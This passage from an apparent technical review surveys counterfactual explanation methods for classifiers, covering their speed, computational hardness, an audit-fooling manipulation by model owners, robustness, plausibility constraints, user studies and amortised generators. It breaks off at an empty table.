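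GeCo took under 300 milliseconds on average to explain a prediction from a single decision tree, about 20 times faster than MACE, in tests on 5,000 cases each from the Credit and Adult data. Schleich and Zhang used a single tree because MACE took half an hour per explanation on a random forest. They did not include OCEAN in the comparison.

GeCo's counterfactuals were also closer than MACE's on average, which shouldn't happen if MACE finds the true minimum. The likely reason is MACE's tolerance, which was left at 0.001. For one person in the Adult data, GeCo raised capital gains to 4,787, while MACE raised them to 4,826 and also added a capital loss of 20. The second change was unnecessary but small enough to fit within the tolerance. On the Credit data, MACE changed 3.4 features on average, compared with 1.3 for GeCo.

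Schleich and Zhang also tested GeCo on artificial classifiers whose best counterfactual they knew. Each classifier required between one and 12 features to pass their own thresholds. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual at close to the minimum distance. Drawing five times as many values narrowed the remaining gap and roughly doubled the running time for the 12-feature classifier. These classifiers suit the method, however, because each condition involves only one feature, whereas in a real forest a change may help only in combination with another.

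GeCo examined about 15,000 to 63,000 candidates per explanation on four datasets, compared with MACEM's 5,100 queries, so it is fast only when the model answers each query quickly. Part of its speed also comes from simplifying the model's code. If only age has changed, for example, a decision tree reduces to a few tests on age. Someone with only query access can run the search but can't simplify the code.

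In a test on a neural network, DiCE was 15.5 times faster than GeCo, but its counterfactuals were 4.4 times farther from the original input and changed about five features instead of two. The test used DiCE's trained generator, so these figures are weak evidence about its gradient or genetic search.

### Which models make the search hard

Complexity theory explains part of this pattern. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

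The review by Artelt and colleagues collects results on how hard it is to compute the smallest counterfactual change. This takes polynomial time for a perceptron, which is a linear classifier like the loan model. It also takes polynomial time for a decision tree, since one can find the closest point in each leaf with the wanted class and take the nearest. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and NP-hard for ensembles of trees. In an ensemble, a small change that leads to approval in one tree may contradict the change needed in another, so the solver has to consider combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about 10^150 combinations, though most are contradictory.

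The difficulty of the problem can also depend on how distance is measured. For a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies an input by its closest training examples, the problem with continuous features takes polynomial time under the Euclidean distance but is NP-complete under the Manhattan distance. With yes-or-no features, it is always NP-complete.

Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can make an easy problem hard. Even for a perceptron, finding the smallest plausible change is NP-complete if a ReLU network determines which inputs are plausible. The loan model would then be easy to explain only if the explanation could describe an unrealistic applicant.

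### Why even a rough answer can be out of reach

Artelt and colleagues show that Wachter's objective is, in general, hard to minimise even approximately. In their version, λ multiplies the size of the change, θ, instead of the squared error. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p(n) is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary features.

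The proof uses 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "x1 is false, or x2 is true, or x3 is false". The task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses hold.

The simplest version uses trees, with one small tree for each of the puzzle's m clauses. Each tree outputs 0 if its clause holds and m·M if it fails, where M is a large number. The model averages the trees, so it outputs 0 if every clause holds and at least M otherwise. The counterfactual search then starts from an input where every variable is false, with a target of 0 and λ = 1.

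If the puzzle has a solution, the minimum of the objective is at most the largest possible change, which is 20 when there are 20 variables and θ counts how many of them change. Any input that breaks a clause has a value of at least M², which is 21,025 if M is 145. For a solvable puzzle, an algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,024 of the minimum would return an input with a value of at most 20 × 1,024 = 20,480. That input could not break a clause, so it would solve the puzzle. If such an algorithm always ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

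The factor can be so large because M is a number stored in the model, so an exponentially larger penalty needs only a modestly larger model. To rule out a factor of 2^100 instead of 1,024, M has to grow to about 5 × 10^15, which has only 16 digits.

This also limits what the theorem means for explanations. The enormous factor measures how badly an answer misses the target output, not how much farther a valid counterfactual is from the original input than the nearest one. In these puzzles, the hard part is finding any valid counterfactual. The construction also relies on a model with huge outputs. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the same gap couldn't arise there with λ = 1.

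Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks will sometimes return a counterfactual roughly ln n times as far from the input as the nearest one, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that is a factor of about 7.

### Continuous features and typical cases

The new theorems don't cover continuous inputs, which usually include income, age and pixel brightness. Researchers can prove that an answer is optimal for linear models and some other convex problems. But for most neural networks with continuous inputs, nobody has established how far from the minimum a gradient search may end up.

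The theorems also describe the worst case. OCEAN solves an NP-hard problem, yet it took about three seconds or less on average for ordinary forests, because real forests are rarely as hard to solve as those that encode 3-SAT problems. Artelt and colleagues call for more analysis of average cases, and suggest that it may be reasonable to accept a counterfactual with good enough properties instead of seeking the best one.

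Parmentier and Vidal draw the opposite conclusion for trees and think optimal explanations should gradually become a requirement. Khouna and colleagues add that heuristics may be unfair, because their errors may be small for some people and large for others, so two similar applicants could be asked to make very different changes.

The two positions mostly concern different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. For a forest of ordinary size, its owner can usually compute the exact answer in a reasonable time. When an exact search would take too long, an integer or constraint programming solver can stop at a time limit and report its best counterfactual, along with a proven lower bound on the smallest possible distance. If the counterfactual's distance is 1.2 and the bound is 1, the applicant knows that the suggested change is at most 20% larger than necessary.

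## Minimal changes tested by manipulation, data rules and people, 2020–2026

A gradient search can miss a closer counterfactual without giving any sign of it, and a dishonest owner can train a model to make this happen.

### Training a model to mislead the search

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, imagine a model owner who wants to favour one group, such as men, and still pass an audit. The auditor runs a counterfactual search for the men and women the model refused and compares the average distance for each group. If women need much larger changes, the model looks unfair. The attack relies on where the search starts, whereas the earlier attack on LIME and SHAP relied on recognising artificial inputs.

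Wachter and colleagues' method, DiCE and the prototype search usually start from the person's own data, and with a neural network, the starting point determines which local minimum they reach. Slack and colleagues train the network together with a small offset, the same for every man. From a man's true data, the search reaches a distant minimum, about as far away as a woman's. If the network's owner first adds the offset to the man's data, the search reaches a much closer minimum. In one example, the offset adds half a year to a man's age.

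The training has two stages. The first makes the network accurate and the offset small, and pushes the network towards approving refused men once the offset is added. The second adjusts the network so that ordinary searches find counterfactuals at similar distances for both groups, while searches that start from the offset data find closer ones for men. Refused men therefore have close counterfactuals that the auditor's search doesn't find.

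The main test used data on American communities, with 99 features. The favoured group was communities without a black majority, and the desired prediction was a low risk of violent crime. The table shows the average distance to the counterfactual for networks trained to fool each search. All distances are measured from the true data, so they include the offset.

| Search | Majority-black communities | Other communities | Other communities, with offset | Reduction |
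|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
| The same with an elastic-net penalty | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Prototype search | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

Slack and colleagues suggest that Wachter and colleagues' search was the easiest to fool because its objective is simple, whereas the prototype search's objective also includes a term for closeness to the data. But the elastic-net version has no such term and was slightly harder to fool than the prototype search, so closeness to the data can't be the whole explanation. DiCE's results might have made an auditor suspicious, since the two groups' distances already differed by 7 before anyone added the offset.

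On the German Credit data, the offset reduced distances by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.2. The searches used just seven features, which leaves less room to hide a closer counterfactual. The paper's results for the prototype search on these data are inconsistent, with average distances of 10.51 for women and 13.98 for men but a reported gap of only 0.06.

The manipulation reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most about three percentage points. Checking plausibility would not have exposed it either, because the counterfactuals found with the offset were more realistic than those found without it.

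The most effective defence was to add random noise to the person's data before searching. Against Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data, this cut the offset's advantage to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75%. Starting the search from a random point left a factor of 4.3, and starting from the average of the positively classified cases left a factor of 16.9. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, as did using a network with a quarter of the parameters, but the smaller network's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

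The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues reply that public agencies often publish their tests. They did not check whether a network trained to fool one search would also fool another.

They also call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal. An exact solver would find the closest counterfactual from any starting point, but MACE, which uses one, was slow even on networks far smaller than theirs, which had four layers of 200 units.

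### How much margin is enough?

In *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2023) prove that a person who aims for the closest counterfactual but falls short on any feature they were changing will not get the desired prediction, because the point they reached would otherwise be a closer counterfactual.

Suppose applicant A plans to raise income by just over 1, the smallest change under the Manhattan distance. If the rise turns out to be even slightly less than 1, the model refuses the loan again. If A aims for 1.25 instead, the loan score is 0.5, so the model still approves the loan if income falls short by less than 0.25 or savings drop by less than 0.5. It would also still approve the loan if retraining changed the constant in the formula from −2 to −2.4. This safety margin makes the change 25% larger.

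Virgolin and Fracaros consider such a margin unnecessary for the features a person is changing, because people can watch their progress and keep going until they reach the target. They prefer that the search add the largest likely setback to the cost of each option. In their example, treating a patient's vitamin deficiency costs 3 units and may need 2.5 more, while treating blood pressure costs 4 and may need 1 more. Treating blood pressure therefore has the lower worst-case cost, 5 units compared with 5.5. The argument against a margin doesn't cover retraining, because people can't see where the new boundary will be.

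Features that should stay the same are harder to protect. An applicant can rebuild lost savings but can't bring inflation back down if the loan also depends on it. The search also can't test every possible change to these features, so Virgolin and Fracaros test 64 random variations of each candidate and penalise candidates whose variations often lose the desired prediction.

They tried this on five datasets, covering credit, income, house prices, productivity and reoffending, with random forests and neural networks. For each one, they set by hand how far features might drift, such as 10% for savings. When the search ignored setbacks, reaching the target typically took about 5 to 10 times as much effort as planned, and over 100 times as much in some cases in the income data. Robust counterfactuals required between 1 and 7 times as much effort as ordinary ones before any setbacks. Whether the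 protection is worth the extra effort therefore depends on how likely setbacks are.

The protection worked very well for the features being changed, but on the credit and income data it often failed for features that should stay the same. On the reoffending data, changes to these features often made the target impossible to reach unless the search had allowed for those changes.

A bank may also have several equally accurate models that disagree about the same applicant. Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, gives the example of an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another. Kinjo's method uses a genetic algorithm to search for changes that improve the predictions of several models at once, within a maximum distance. It returns a set of options in which no option beats another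 on every model.

Kinjo tested it on simulated data, where the true outcome is known, and counted how many recommended changes improved that outcome. The models predicted a number, and the aim was to raise it. The table shows the results for the harder of two simulations, in which the true outcome had sudden jumps.

| Method | Changes that improved the true outcome | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
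| Wachter and colleagues' search | 63.5% | 2.61 |
| DiCE | 63.2% | 2.97 |
| Kinjo's method, three models | 96.0% | 2.78 |

Going 7% further than Wachter and colleagues' search thus made the recommendations far more reliable. But both older methods used only the model with the lowest prediction error, a set of boosted trees. A search that used only the neural network improved the true outcome every time, at a distance of 3.02. Combining models therefore did not beat the best single model, although nobody working with real data would have known which one that was. Adding a fourth, much less accurate model to the combination reduced the success rate to 79%.

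In a separate test of the same simulation, raising the maximum distance from 1 to 3 increased the share of real improvements from 65% to 80%. Raising it to 5 added only two percentage points. A small increase in distance seems to provide most of the gain in robustness, but each figure comes from just 20 inputs. The same limit of 3 had given 96% in the main test.

### Counterfactuals that break the rules of the data

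A robust counterfactual can still be unrealistic. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, check realism with explicit rules instead of the distance to real data or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A denial constraint describes a combination that must not occur, such as a person under 17 with a doctorate. Some constraints compare two records. For example, a flat with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have less floor area. A program finds two-record rules that hold throughout a dataset, and the researchers wrote some single-record rules by hand.

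They applied several existing methods to ten people from the Adult census data.

| Method | People with a counterfactual | Average rules broken | Counterfactuals breaking at least one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 9 of 10 | 4.11 | 100% |
| CCHVAE, which uses a generative model | 10 of 10 | 3.90 | 100% |
| CRUDS, which uses a generative model | 8 of 10 | 3.50 | 100% |
| Feature tweaking | 3 of 10 | 3.67 | 100% |

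Growing Spheres and another method, CLUE, found no counterfactuals. Virgolin and Fracaros had also found Growing Spheres unreliable on data with many categories, which it has to treat as numbers.

Ten people is a small sample, but DiCE did no better in a larger test. All of its counterfactuals for the Adult data broke at least one rule, as did 97% of those for New York housing and 56% of those for a larger census dataset.

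But a counterfactual that breaks a rule can still be possible. On the Adult data, DiCE's counterfactuals broke an average of 4.2 rules, of which only 0.8 were written by hand. The others came from patterns in the data, some of which are accidental. In the paper's housing example, the data include a 704-square-foot three-bedroom flat in Brooklyn. Under the floor-area rule, no flat with one bedroom and one bathroom can then be larger than 704 square feet, although such flats can exist, even if they are unusual.

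Asael and colleagues repair counterfactuals in two alternating steps. DiCE proposes a counterfactual, and a solver moves it to the nearest point that obeys every rule. If the model no longer gives the desired prediction there, DiCE starts again from the repaired point. For one Manhattan flat, DiCE increased the floor area from 679 to 1,750 square feet to push the predicted price above $1 million. The solver cut the area back to 704 square feet, and the predicted price no longer exceeded $1 million. After another round, the method found a counterfactual with three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet that met the price target and obeyed every rule.

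The repaired counterfactuals never broke a rule, as the method guarantees. They were less than 10% further from the original than DiCE's on the Adult data and on a synthetic tax dataset, and up to about 31% further on the larger census data. On the housing data, they were 36% to 45% closer, because DiCE's changes there had been much larger than necessary. The repair took up to 10.5 times as long as DiCE alone, and about five minutes on the larger census data.

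Returning the nearest suitable real record would also satisfy the rules. But on three of the four datasets, this moved the point 63% to 197% further than the solver did, and it sometimes failed because no record matched the features that had to stay fixed.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, which uses softer rules. DANCE learns a graph of which features depend on which others, or takes one from an expert. In its simplest form, it predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the features it depends on, and penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the counterfactual's value. If income usually rises with years of education, changing only one of them incurs a penalty. The search only needs to query the model, and it also rewards proximity, sparsity and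 diversity.

Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with other methods, including DiCE, the prototype search and Wachter and colleagues' method, on 140 public datasets. DANCE ranked significantly higher on plausibility, sparsity and the model's confidence in the new class. DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method gave more diverse results, but the diversity of Wachter and colleagues' method came from its random starts, and it did very badly on plausibility.

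The plausibility test gave DANCE an advantage, because its score was the same penalty that DANCE minimises. DANCE even scored better than LUX, which returns only real records. Real people rarely match a linear prediction exactly, so an artificial record that does can score better than any real one.

When DANCE was tested with and without the penalty, the penalty improved plausibility by about 20%, but it worsened sparsity and diversity and lowered the model's confidence in the new class by 10%. Sparsity worsened because when the search changes one feature, it must also change the features that depend on it.

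The team also used DANCE, with a graph drawn up by marketing experts, on 5,000 email campaigns that a model had rated as poor. DANCE found a change that improved the rating for 65% of them, most often a different sending time. However, the model's accuracy was only 67%, and the test didn't measure whether more people opened the emails.

### What people prefer

Most researchers have assumed, without asking people, that they want small, sparse and realistic changes. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and found that only about a fifth had been tested on users. Just seven had been compared with another method in a user study. They knew of no study that had established which distance measure best matches people's sense of closeness. They also cite experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people gave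 better ratings to explanations that changed two or three features than to those that changed one.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to explain misclassified digits and doodles by changing them, then compared the resulting counterfactuals with those of four algorithms, including CEM, the prototype search and Wachter and colleagues' method. People made larger, meaningful changes rather than minimal edits, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other class.

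This supports the idea behind class prototypes, but not any particular algorithm. However, someone who redraws a bad 9 is probably thinking about what a good 9 looks like rather than where the classifier's boundary lies. The edits show what people find meaningful, which may differ from what would teach them most about the model. In a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, people doing an abstract task learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

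In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores for counterfactuals predict people's opinions of them. They used Seldon's prototype search to explain boosted-tree models of mushroom edibility, obesity and heart disease. The search found valid counterfactuals for only 46%, 50% and 42% of the test cases, respectively. They then showed 85 of the valid counterfactuals to 167 people, who rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction.

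Across all 85 explanations, proximity, sparsity and four other scores had almost no correlation with the average rating. The exception was the trust score, which compares a counterfactual's distance from its new class with its distance from the others. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Combining several scores didn't help much, since on average even the best type of prediction model did worse than guessing the mean rating.

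The results also varied between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues report that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive ones for obesity, and found no clear pattern for heart disease. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because the paper describes a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no") but does not mention reversing it. Without a reversal, a positive correlation would mean that people liked an explanation less.

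The weak correlations don't prove that the scores are useless. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Participants also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any score can predict their opinions.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Its 206 participants rated counterfactuals for satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility, completeness and trust. Complexity appeared independent of the other qualities, so a more detailed explanation was not necessarily less satisfying.

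Some of the disagreement may arise because people differ in what they find difficult. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested this by asking people which of two sets of changes they would rather make to get a loan. In a pilot study, 63% preferred counterfactuals with the best plain proximity, and 69% preferred those with the best sparsity, over alternatives that used one set of feature weights for everybody. In the main study, a distance weighted by how hard each person thought each feature was to change predicted 84% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

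If applicant A finds a unit of income three times as hard to gain as a unit of savings, raising income by 1 has a weighted distance of 3. Raising savings by 2 has a weighted distance of 2, so it becomes the better suggestion. These weights can't be worked out from the model or the training data, so someone has to ask A first.

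## Generators that replace the search, 2021–2026

Nearly every method so far runs a new search for each applicant, and another one if the applicant rules out a suggested change. An amortised generator does most of this work during training, when it learns from many examples how to change an input. It can then produce a counterfactual for a new input in a single pass.

Van Looveren and Klaise, who designed the prototype search in 2019, switched to generators two years later. Prototypes had shortened the search, but each explanation still required one. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) consider such searches impractical for large amounts of data. Their generator needs only query access to the model, whereas earlier generators needed the model's gradients during training.

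### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good actions. Here, an action is a proposed counterfactual, and the reward is 1 if the model assigns it the intended class and 0 otherwise.

The method trains two neural networks together. The actor proposes counterfactuals, and the critic predicts the reward for each one. The actor learns to improve its proposals by using the gradient of the critic's prediction, because the true reward jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient.

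An autoencoder, trained beforehand on the same data, converts inputs to encodings and back. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take 128 training inputs, and choose a random target class and a random set of permitted changes for each.
2. Query the model for the current class of each input, and encode the inputs.
3. Let the actor propose an encoding for each counterfactual, and add random noise so that it tries new options.
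4. Decode the proposals, and move any feature outside its permitted range back into it.
5. Query the model on the results, and store the rewards in a memory of the latest 128,000 trials.
6. Draw a batch of trials from this memory. Adjust the critic to predict their rewards better, and the actor to make proposals that the critic rates more highly.

The actor minimises

−Q + λs·(size of the change) + λc·‖e − ENC(DEC(e))‖²

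where Q is the critic's predicted reward, e is the proposed encoding, and DEC is the decoder, including the correction in step 4. The last term is large when decoding a proposal and encoding it again gives a different encoding, which suggests an unusual input. For tables, Samoilescu and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

Suppose the actor works directly on applicant A's features and proposes (0.7, 0.3). The loan score is −0.3, so the reward is 0. Noise might move the proposal to (0.85, 0.4), where the score is 0.1 and the reward is 1. From many such trials, the critic learns where approvals begin, and its gradient moves the actor's proposals toward approval. The critic can be wrong, as ACE's surrogate can, but one query to the loan model checks the final proposal.

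However, the actor uses the same weights for every applicant and learns to do well on average. It proposes one change for A and stops, whereas a search would keep looking for a smaller one.

The permitted changes vary during training, so the same actor can handle different restrictions later. In one example, the model predicts that a 40-year-old salesman earns at most $50,000. He may change his education, occupation, employer and age within set limits. The generator suggests a master's degree and a white-collar job. Randomly varying the restrictions also produces different counterfactuals for the same person.

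### The same advice for everyone

Samoilescu and colleagues tested the generator on five datasets with five kinds of classifier, using up to 1,000 inputs per test. The table shows the results for the Adult census data. The last column gives the distance between the distribution of the counterfactuals and that of real cases with the intended prediction, for predictions of at most $50,000 and above $50,000.

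| Method | Validity | Categorical features changed | Numerical change | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 98.6% | 11% | 0.19 | 0.036 / 0.043 |
| DiCE, random search | 99.9% | 5% | 1.76 | 0.056 / 0.148 |
| DiCE, genetic search | 33.9% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.028 / 0.034 |
| Nearest suitable training example | 91.0% | 20% | 0.39 | 0.045 / 0.013 |

The genetic search has the smallest average numerical changes, but only because the average covers just the third of cases it solved. The fairest comparison is with DiCE's random search, which changed fewer categorical features on all four datasets that have them. The generator made smaller numerical changes on all four datasets with numerical features. On a dataset with seven classes, the generator's validity fell to 87%, compared with 93% for the random search and 100% for the nearest training example.

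The other methods had up to ten seconds per explanation, or about 2.7 hours for 1,000. The generator produced all its counterfactuals within a few seconds, not counting training.

The paper's appendix lists 20 examples of people predicted to earn at most $50,000. In all 20, the generator raised capital gains to between $5,744 and $9,586, and in 18 it changed nothing else. The classifier may well respond strongly to capital gains, so these explanations could be faithful to it. But once an actor has found a change that works for nearly everyone, training does little to push it towards changes that suit a particular person.

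Some of the changes are also unnecessary. To lower the prediction for a 58-year-old salesman, the generator gave him a blue-collar job and added capital gains of $12 and losses of $2. A search that ended by restoring features, as Growing Spheres does, would probably have removed these small amounts.

Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2021), in *ReLAX*, also use reinforcement learning, but build each counterfactual through a sequence of decisions instead of proposing it in one step. They report sparser counterfactuals than earlier methods.

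### MCCE: sampling from the data

*MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) returned to random sampling. It learns what real data look like, draws thousands of artificial cases, and keeps the one that best explains the decision.

MCCE first separates the features that must stay fixed, such as age and sex, from those that may change. It then models the changeable features one at a time, each given the fixed features and the ones already drawn:

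p(x1, x2, … | fixed) = p(x1 | fixed)·p(x2 | fixed, x1)·…

MCCE represents each conditional distribution with a decision tree. To explain a decision about a 40-year-old, for example, it might first draw a number of loans from people of similar age in the training data, then draw an income from people of similar age with that number of loans. Every value comes from a real person, though the combination is usually new.

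LIME's noise does not preserve relationships between features. If standardised income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, people with an income of 1.5 have average savings of 1.2, but LIME would draw their savings from around 0 whatever their income. LIME also fits a surrogate to its samples, whereas MCCE uses its own samples as candidate explanations and checks each one on the model.

MCCE discards the draws that don't get the desired prediction, keeps those that change the fewest features, and returns the closest of these by Gower distance. Because it considers the number of changed features before distance, it can return a larger change than necessary. For applicant A, MCCE would choose a draw at (1.5, 0) over one at (0.81, 0.41), because the first changes only income. A numerical feature counts as unchanged only if the draw matches its original value exactly.

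The first version drew 50,000 cases for each person. The table compares it with other methods on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset. "Total change" is the sum of the scaled changes, and the next column gives the average distance to the five nearest real cases.

| Method | Validity | Features changed | Total change | Distance to real cases | Minutes for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 100% | 4.94 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 12.4 |
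| DiCE | 100% | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 5.50 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 48% | 6.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 308 |
| Best real record | 100% | 3.42 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| MCCE | 100% | 2.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 39.5 |

The search methods did best on most individual measures. CEM made the smallest changes, DiCE changed the fewest features, and Growing Spheres was the fastest. MCCE came second in both size and number of changes among the methods that always succeeded, so it is a good compromise. CEM's average of 4.94 changed features may be misleading. On average, 3.94 of them could individually be restored to their original values without changing the counterfactual's prediction, and in the one example printed in the paper, CEM changed only capital gains.

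Individual counterfactuals show the value of sampling from a learned data distribution more clearly than the averages do. Growing Spheres gave one person a negative capital loss, and DiCE raised a person's debt ratio from 0 to 1,097 in a credit dataset. MCCE can't produce such values unless someone in the training data has them.

MCCE needs little training data. With 100 training examples from the Adult dataset, choosing the best real record gave a valid counterfactual for 13% of test cases, while MCCE, fitted to samples of the same size, produced one for all of them. Its counterfactuals changed an average of 2.39 features, compared with 2.29 when it used all the data.

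In a revised version, Redelmeier and colleagues added the model's decision to the features on which the trees depend. MCCE then draws only from cases like those the model approves, although it still checks each draw. On the Adult data, it found a counterfactual for all 1,000 people with 50 draws per person, compared with 5,000 draws per person without this addition. The revised method took 6 to 34 seconds in total on each of four datasets.

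### DiCoFlex: learning from the nearest approved cases

A counterfactual can be valid and quick to generate but still unrealistic. Earlier fast methods often produced unrealistic counterfactuals, so *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* presents VCNet, a generator that adds realism constraints. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a generator to imitate real cases directly.

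DiCoFlex uses a normalising flow, a neural network that can turn random Gaussian noise into realistic data and back again. Because every step is reversible, the flow gives an exact probability density for any counterfactual x′:

p(x′ | x0, y′) = pZ(f(x′))·|det J|

Here f turns the counterfactual x′ back into noise, given the original input x0 and the target class y′. The noise has density pZ, and the determinant of J measures how much f stretches or compresses space around x′.

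Training the flow requires examples of good counterfactuals, and none are available. For each training input, Furman and colleagues therefore find the K nearest examples that the model puts in the target class and pick one at random. The flow learns to give these examples a high density. If B and the saver were the only approved cases, the flow would learn to produce points resembling them for applicant A.

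This is close to the idea behind the prototype search, but nothing keeps the result near the decision boundary. On the Adult data, the model gave DiCoFlex's counterfactuals an average probability of 0.998 for the intended class, compared with 0.578 for those from Wachter and colleagues' search. DiCoFlex's counterfactuals were therefore typical of their new class but gave little information about where the decision changes.

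Users can change the distance that defines "nearest" without retraining. The table below shows results for the Adult data. The sparse version uses a setting that favours small changes to most numerical features. TABCF is a search that uses a generative model. Lower outlier scores indicate more realistic cases.

| Method | Validity | Numerical distance | Categorical features changed | Numerical features changed | Outlier score | Seconds each |
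|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoFlex | 100% | 0.58 | 52% | 50% | 2.16 | 0.001 |
| DiCoFlex, sparse | 100% | 0.37 | 57% | 35% | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| DiCE | 100% | 5.10 | 56% | 58% | 3.82 | over 10 |
| TABCF | 100% | 3.13 | 26% | 35% | 3.75 | over 10 |

The 100% validity doesn't show how often a single pass through the flow succeeds, because for the methods that give several answers, Furman and colleagues generated up to 100 counterfactuals per input and then selected ten by validity alone. The timing, however, is for a single counterfactual per input.

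DiCoFlex scores very well on distance and realism, but not on every dataset. On bank marketing data, it changed 50% of the categorical features, compared with 11% for DiCE. On the Give Me Some Credit data, DiCE had a better outlier score than DiCoFlex (0.40 against 0.86). On Lending Club loans, TABCF's counterfactuals were closer to the originals and had a tenth of DiCoFlex's outlier score.

DiCoFlex does not strictly enforce restrictions on which features may change. It changed a person's sex in 4.5% of cases when that feature was restricted, compared with 20% when it was not. MCCE and the 2021 reinforcement-learning method enforce such restrictions exactly.

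### PAR: a generator that still needs a little search

Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, define the best counterfactual as the most probable accepted case that respects limits on what may change. To measure probability, they train one probabilistic circuit on accepted cases and another on refused ones. A probabilistic circuit combines simple distributions of single features through sums and products, and can calculate the exact probability of any case. PAR sorts numbers into ranges first, so it gives a range of incomes rather than an exact figure.

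The generator learns to produce cases that the classifier accepts, that are likely among accepted cases and unlikely among refused ones, and that differ from the original in few features. Like CEM, PAR needs the classifier's gradients for this.

The generator's inputs are the fixed features, the probability of the person's data among accepted cases, and a summary of how far away and how typical the nearest accepted cases are. It doesn't receive the person's changeable features. If income and savings are both changeable, two applicants with very different finances could give it the same inputs. This may be one reason its changes are large.

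Sabu and colleagues therefore add a short local search. If the generator's answer is valid, the search removes unnecessary changes. Otherwise, it tries changing single features until the prediction flips. The table compares both versions with LiCE, an integer-programming method that Nemecek and colleagues published in 2025.

| Dataset and method | Validity | Distance | Features changed | Seconds |
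|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, LiCE | 92.0% | 1.68 | 2.90 | 17.7 |
| Adult, PAR | 93.6% | 9.23 | 4.75 | 0.20 |
| Adult, PAR with local search | 98.5% | 6.43 | 3.26 | 1.13 |
| German Credit, LiCE | 99.1% | 0.47 | 1.22 | 2.93 |
| German Credit, PAR | 95.4% | 10.49 | 6.92 | 0.09 |
| German Credit, PAR with local search | 100% | 6.00 | 3.59 | 1.02 |
| Give Me Some Credit, LiCE | 6.1% | 15.21 | 5.20 | 122.5 |
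| Give Me Some Credit, PAR | 85.7% | 11.86 | 4.65 | 0.21 |
| Give Me Some Credit, PAR with local search | 99.2% | 6.28 | 2.22 | 1.26 |

On German Credit, LiCE's counterfactuals were about 13 times closer to the original input than those from PAR with local search, and they changed a third as many features. PAR did clearly better on Give Me Some Credit, where LiCE rarely found a valid counterfactual. The local search improved validity, distance and sparsity on all three datasets but took most of the running time.

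The table leaves out plausibility because the scores aren't comparable. PAR assigns probabilities to ranges of values, while the other methods assign them to the original values. PAR also explains a different classifier, trained on the ranges. PAR's average negative log-likelihood on Adult is 11.8, compared with 12.9 for LiCE, but the change of representation alone could produce such a gap.

Tests suggest that PAR's objective could be simpler. Without local search, dropping the term for refused cases made the counterfactuals more probable on all three datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, it also raised validity from 86% to 96%.

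### How many explanations repay the training?

If training takes T seconds, the generator saves time overall once the number of explanations exceeds

T / (seconds per search − seconds per generated explanation)

Samoilescu and colleagues report training steps but not hours, so the next table gives the number of explanations needed to offset each hour of training. MCCE takes only seconds to set up, so its comparison depends on the time per explanation.

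| Generator and search | Search, seconds | Generator, seconds | Explanations per hour of training |
|---|---|---|---|
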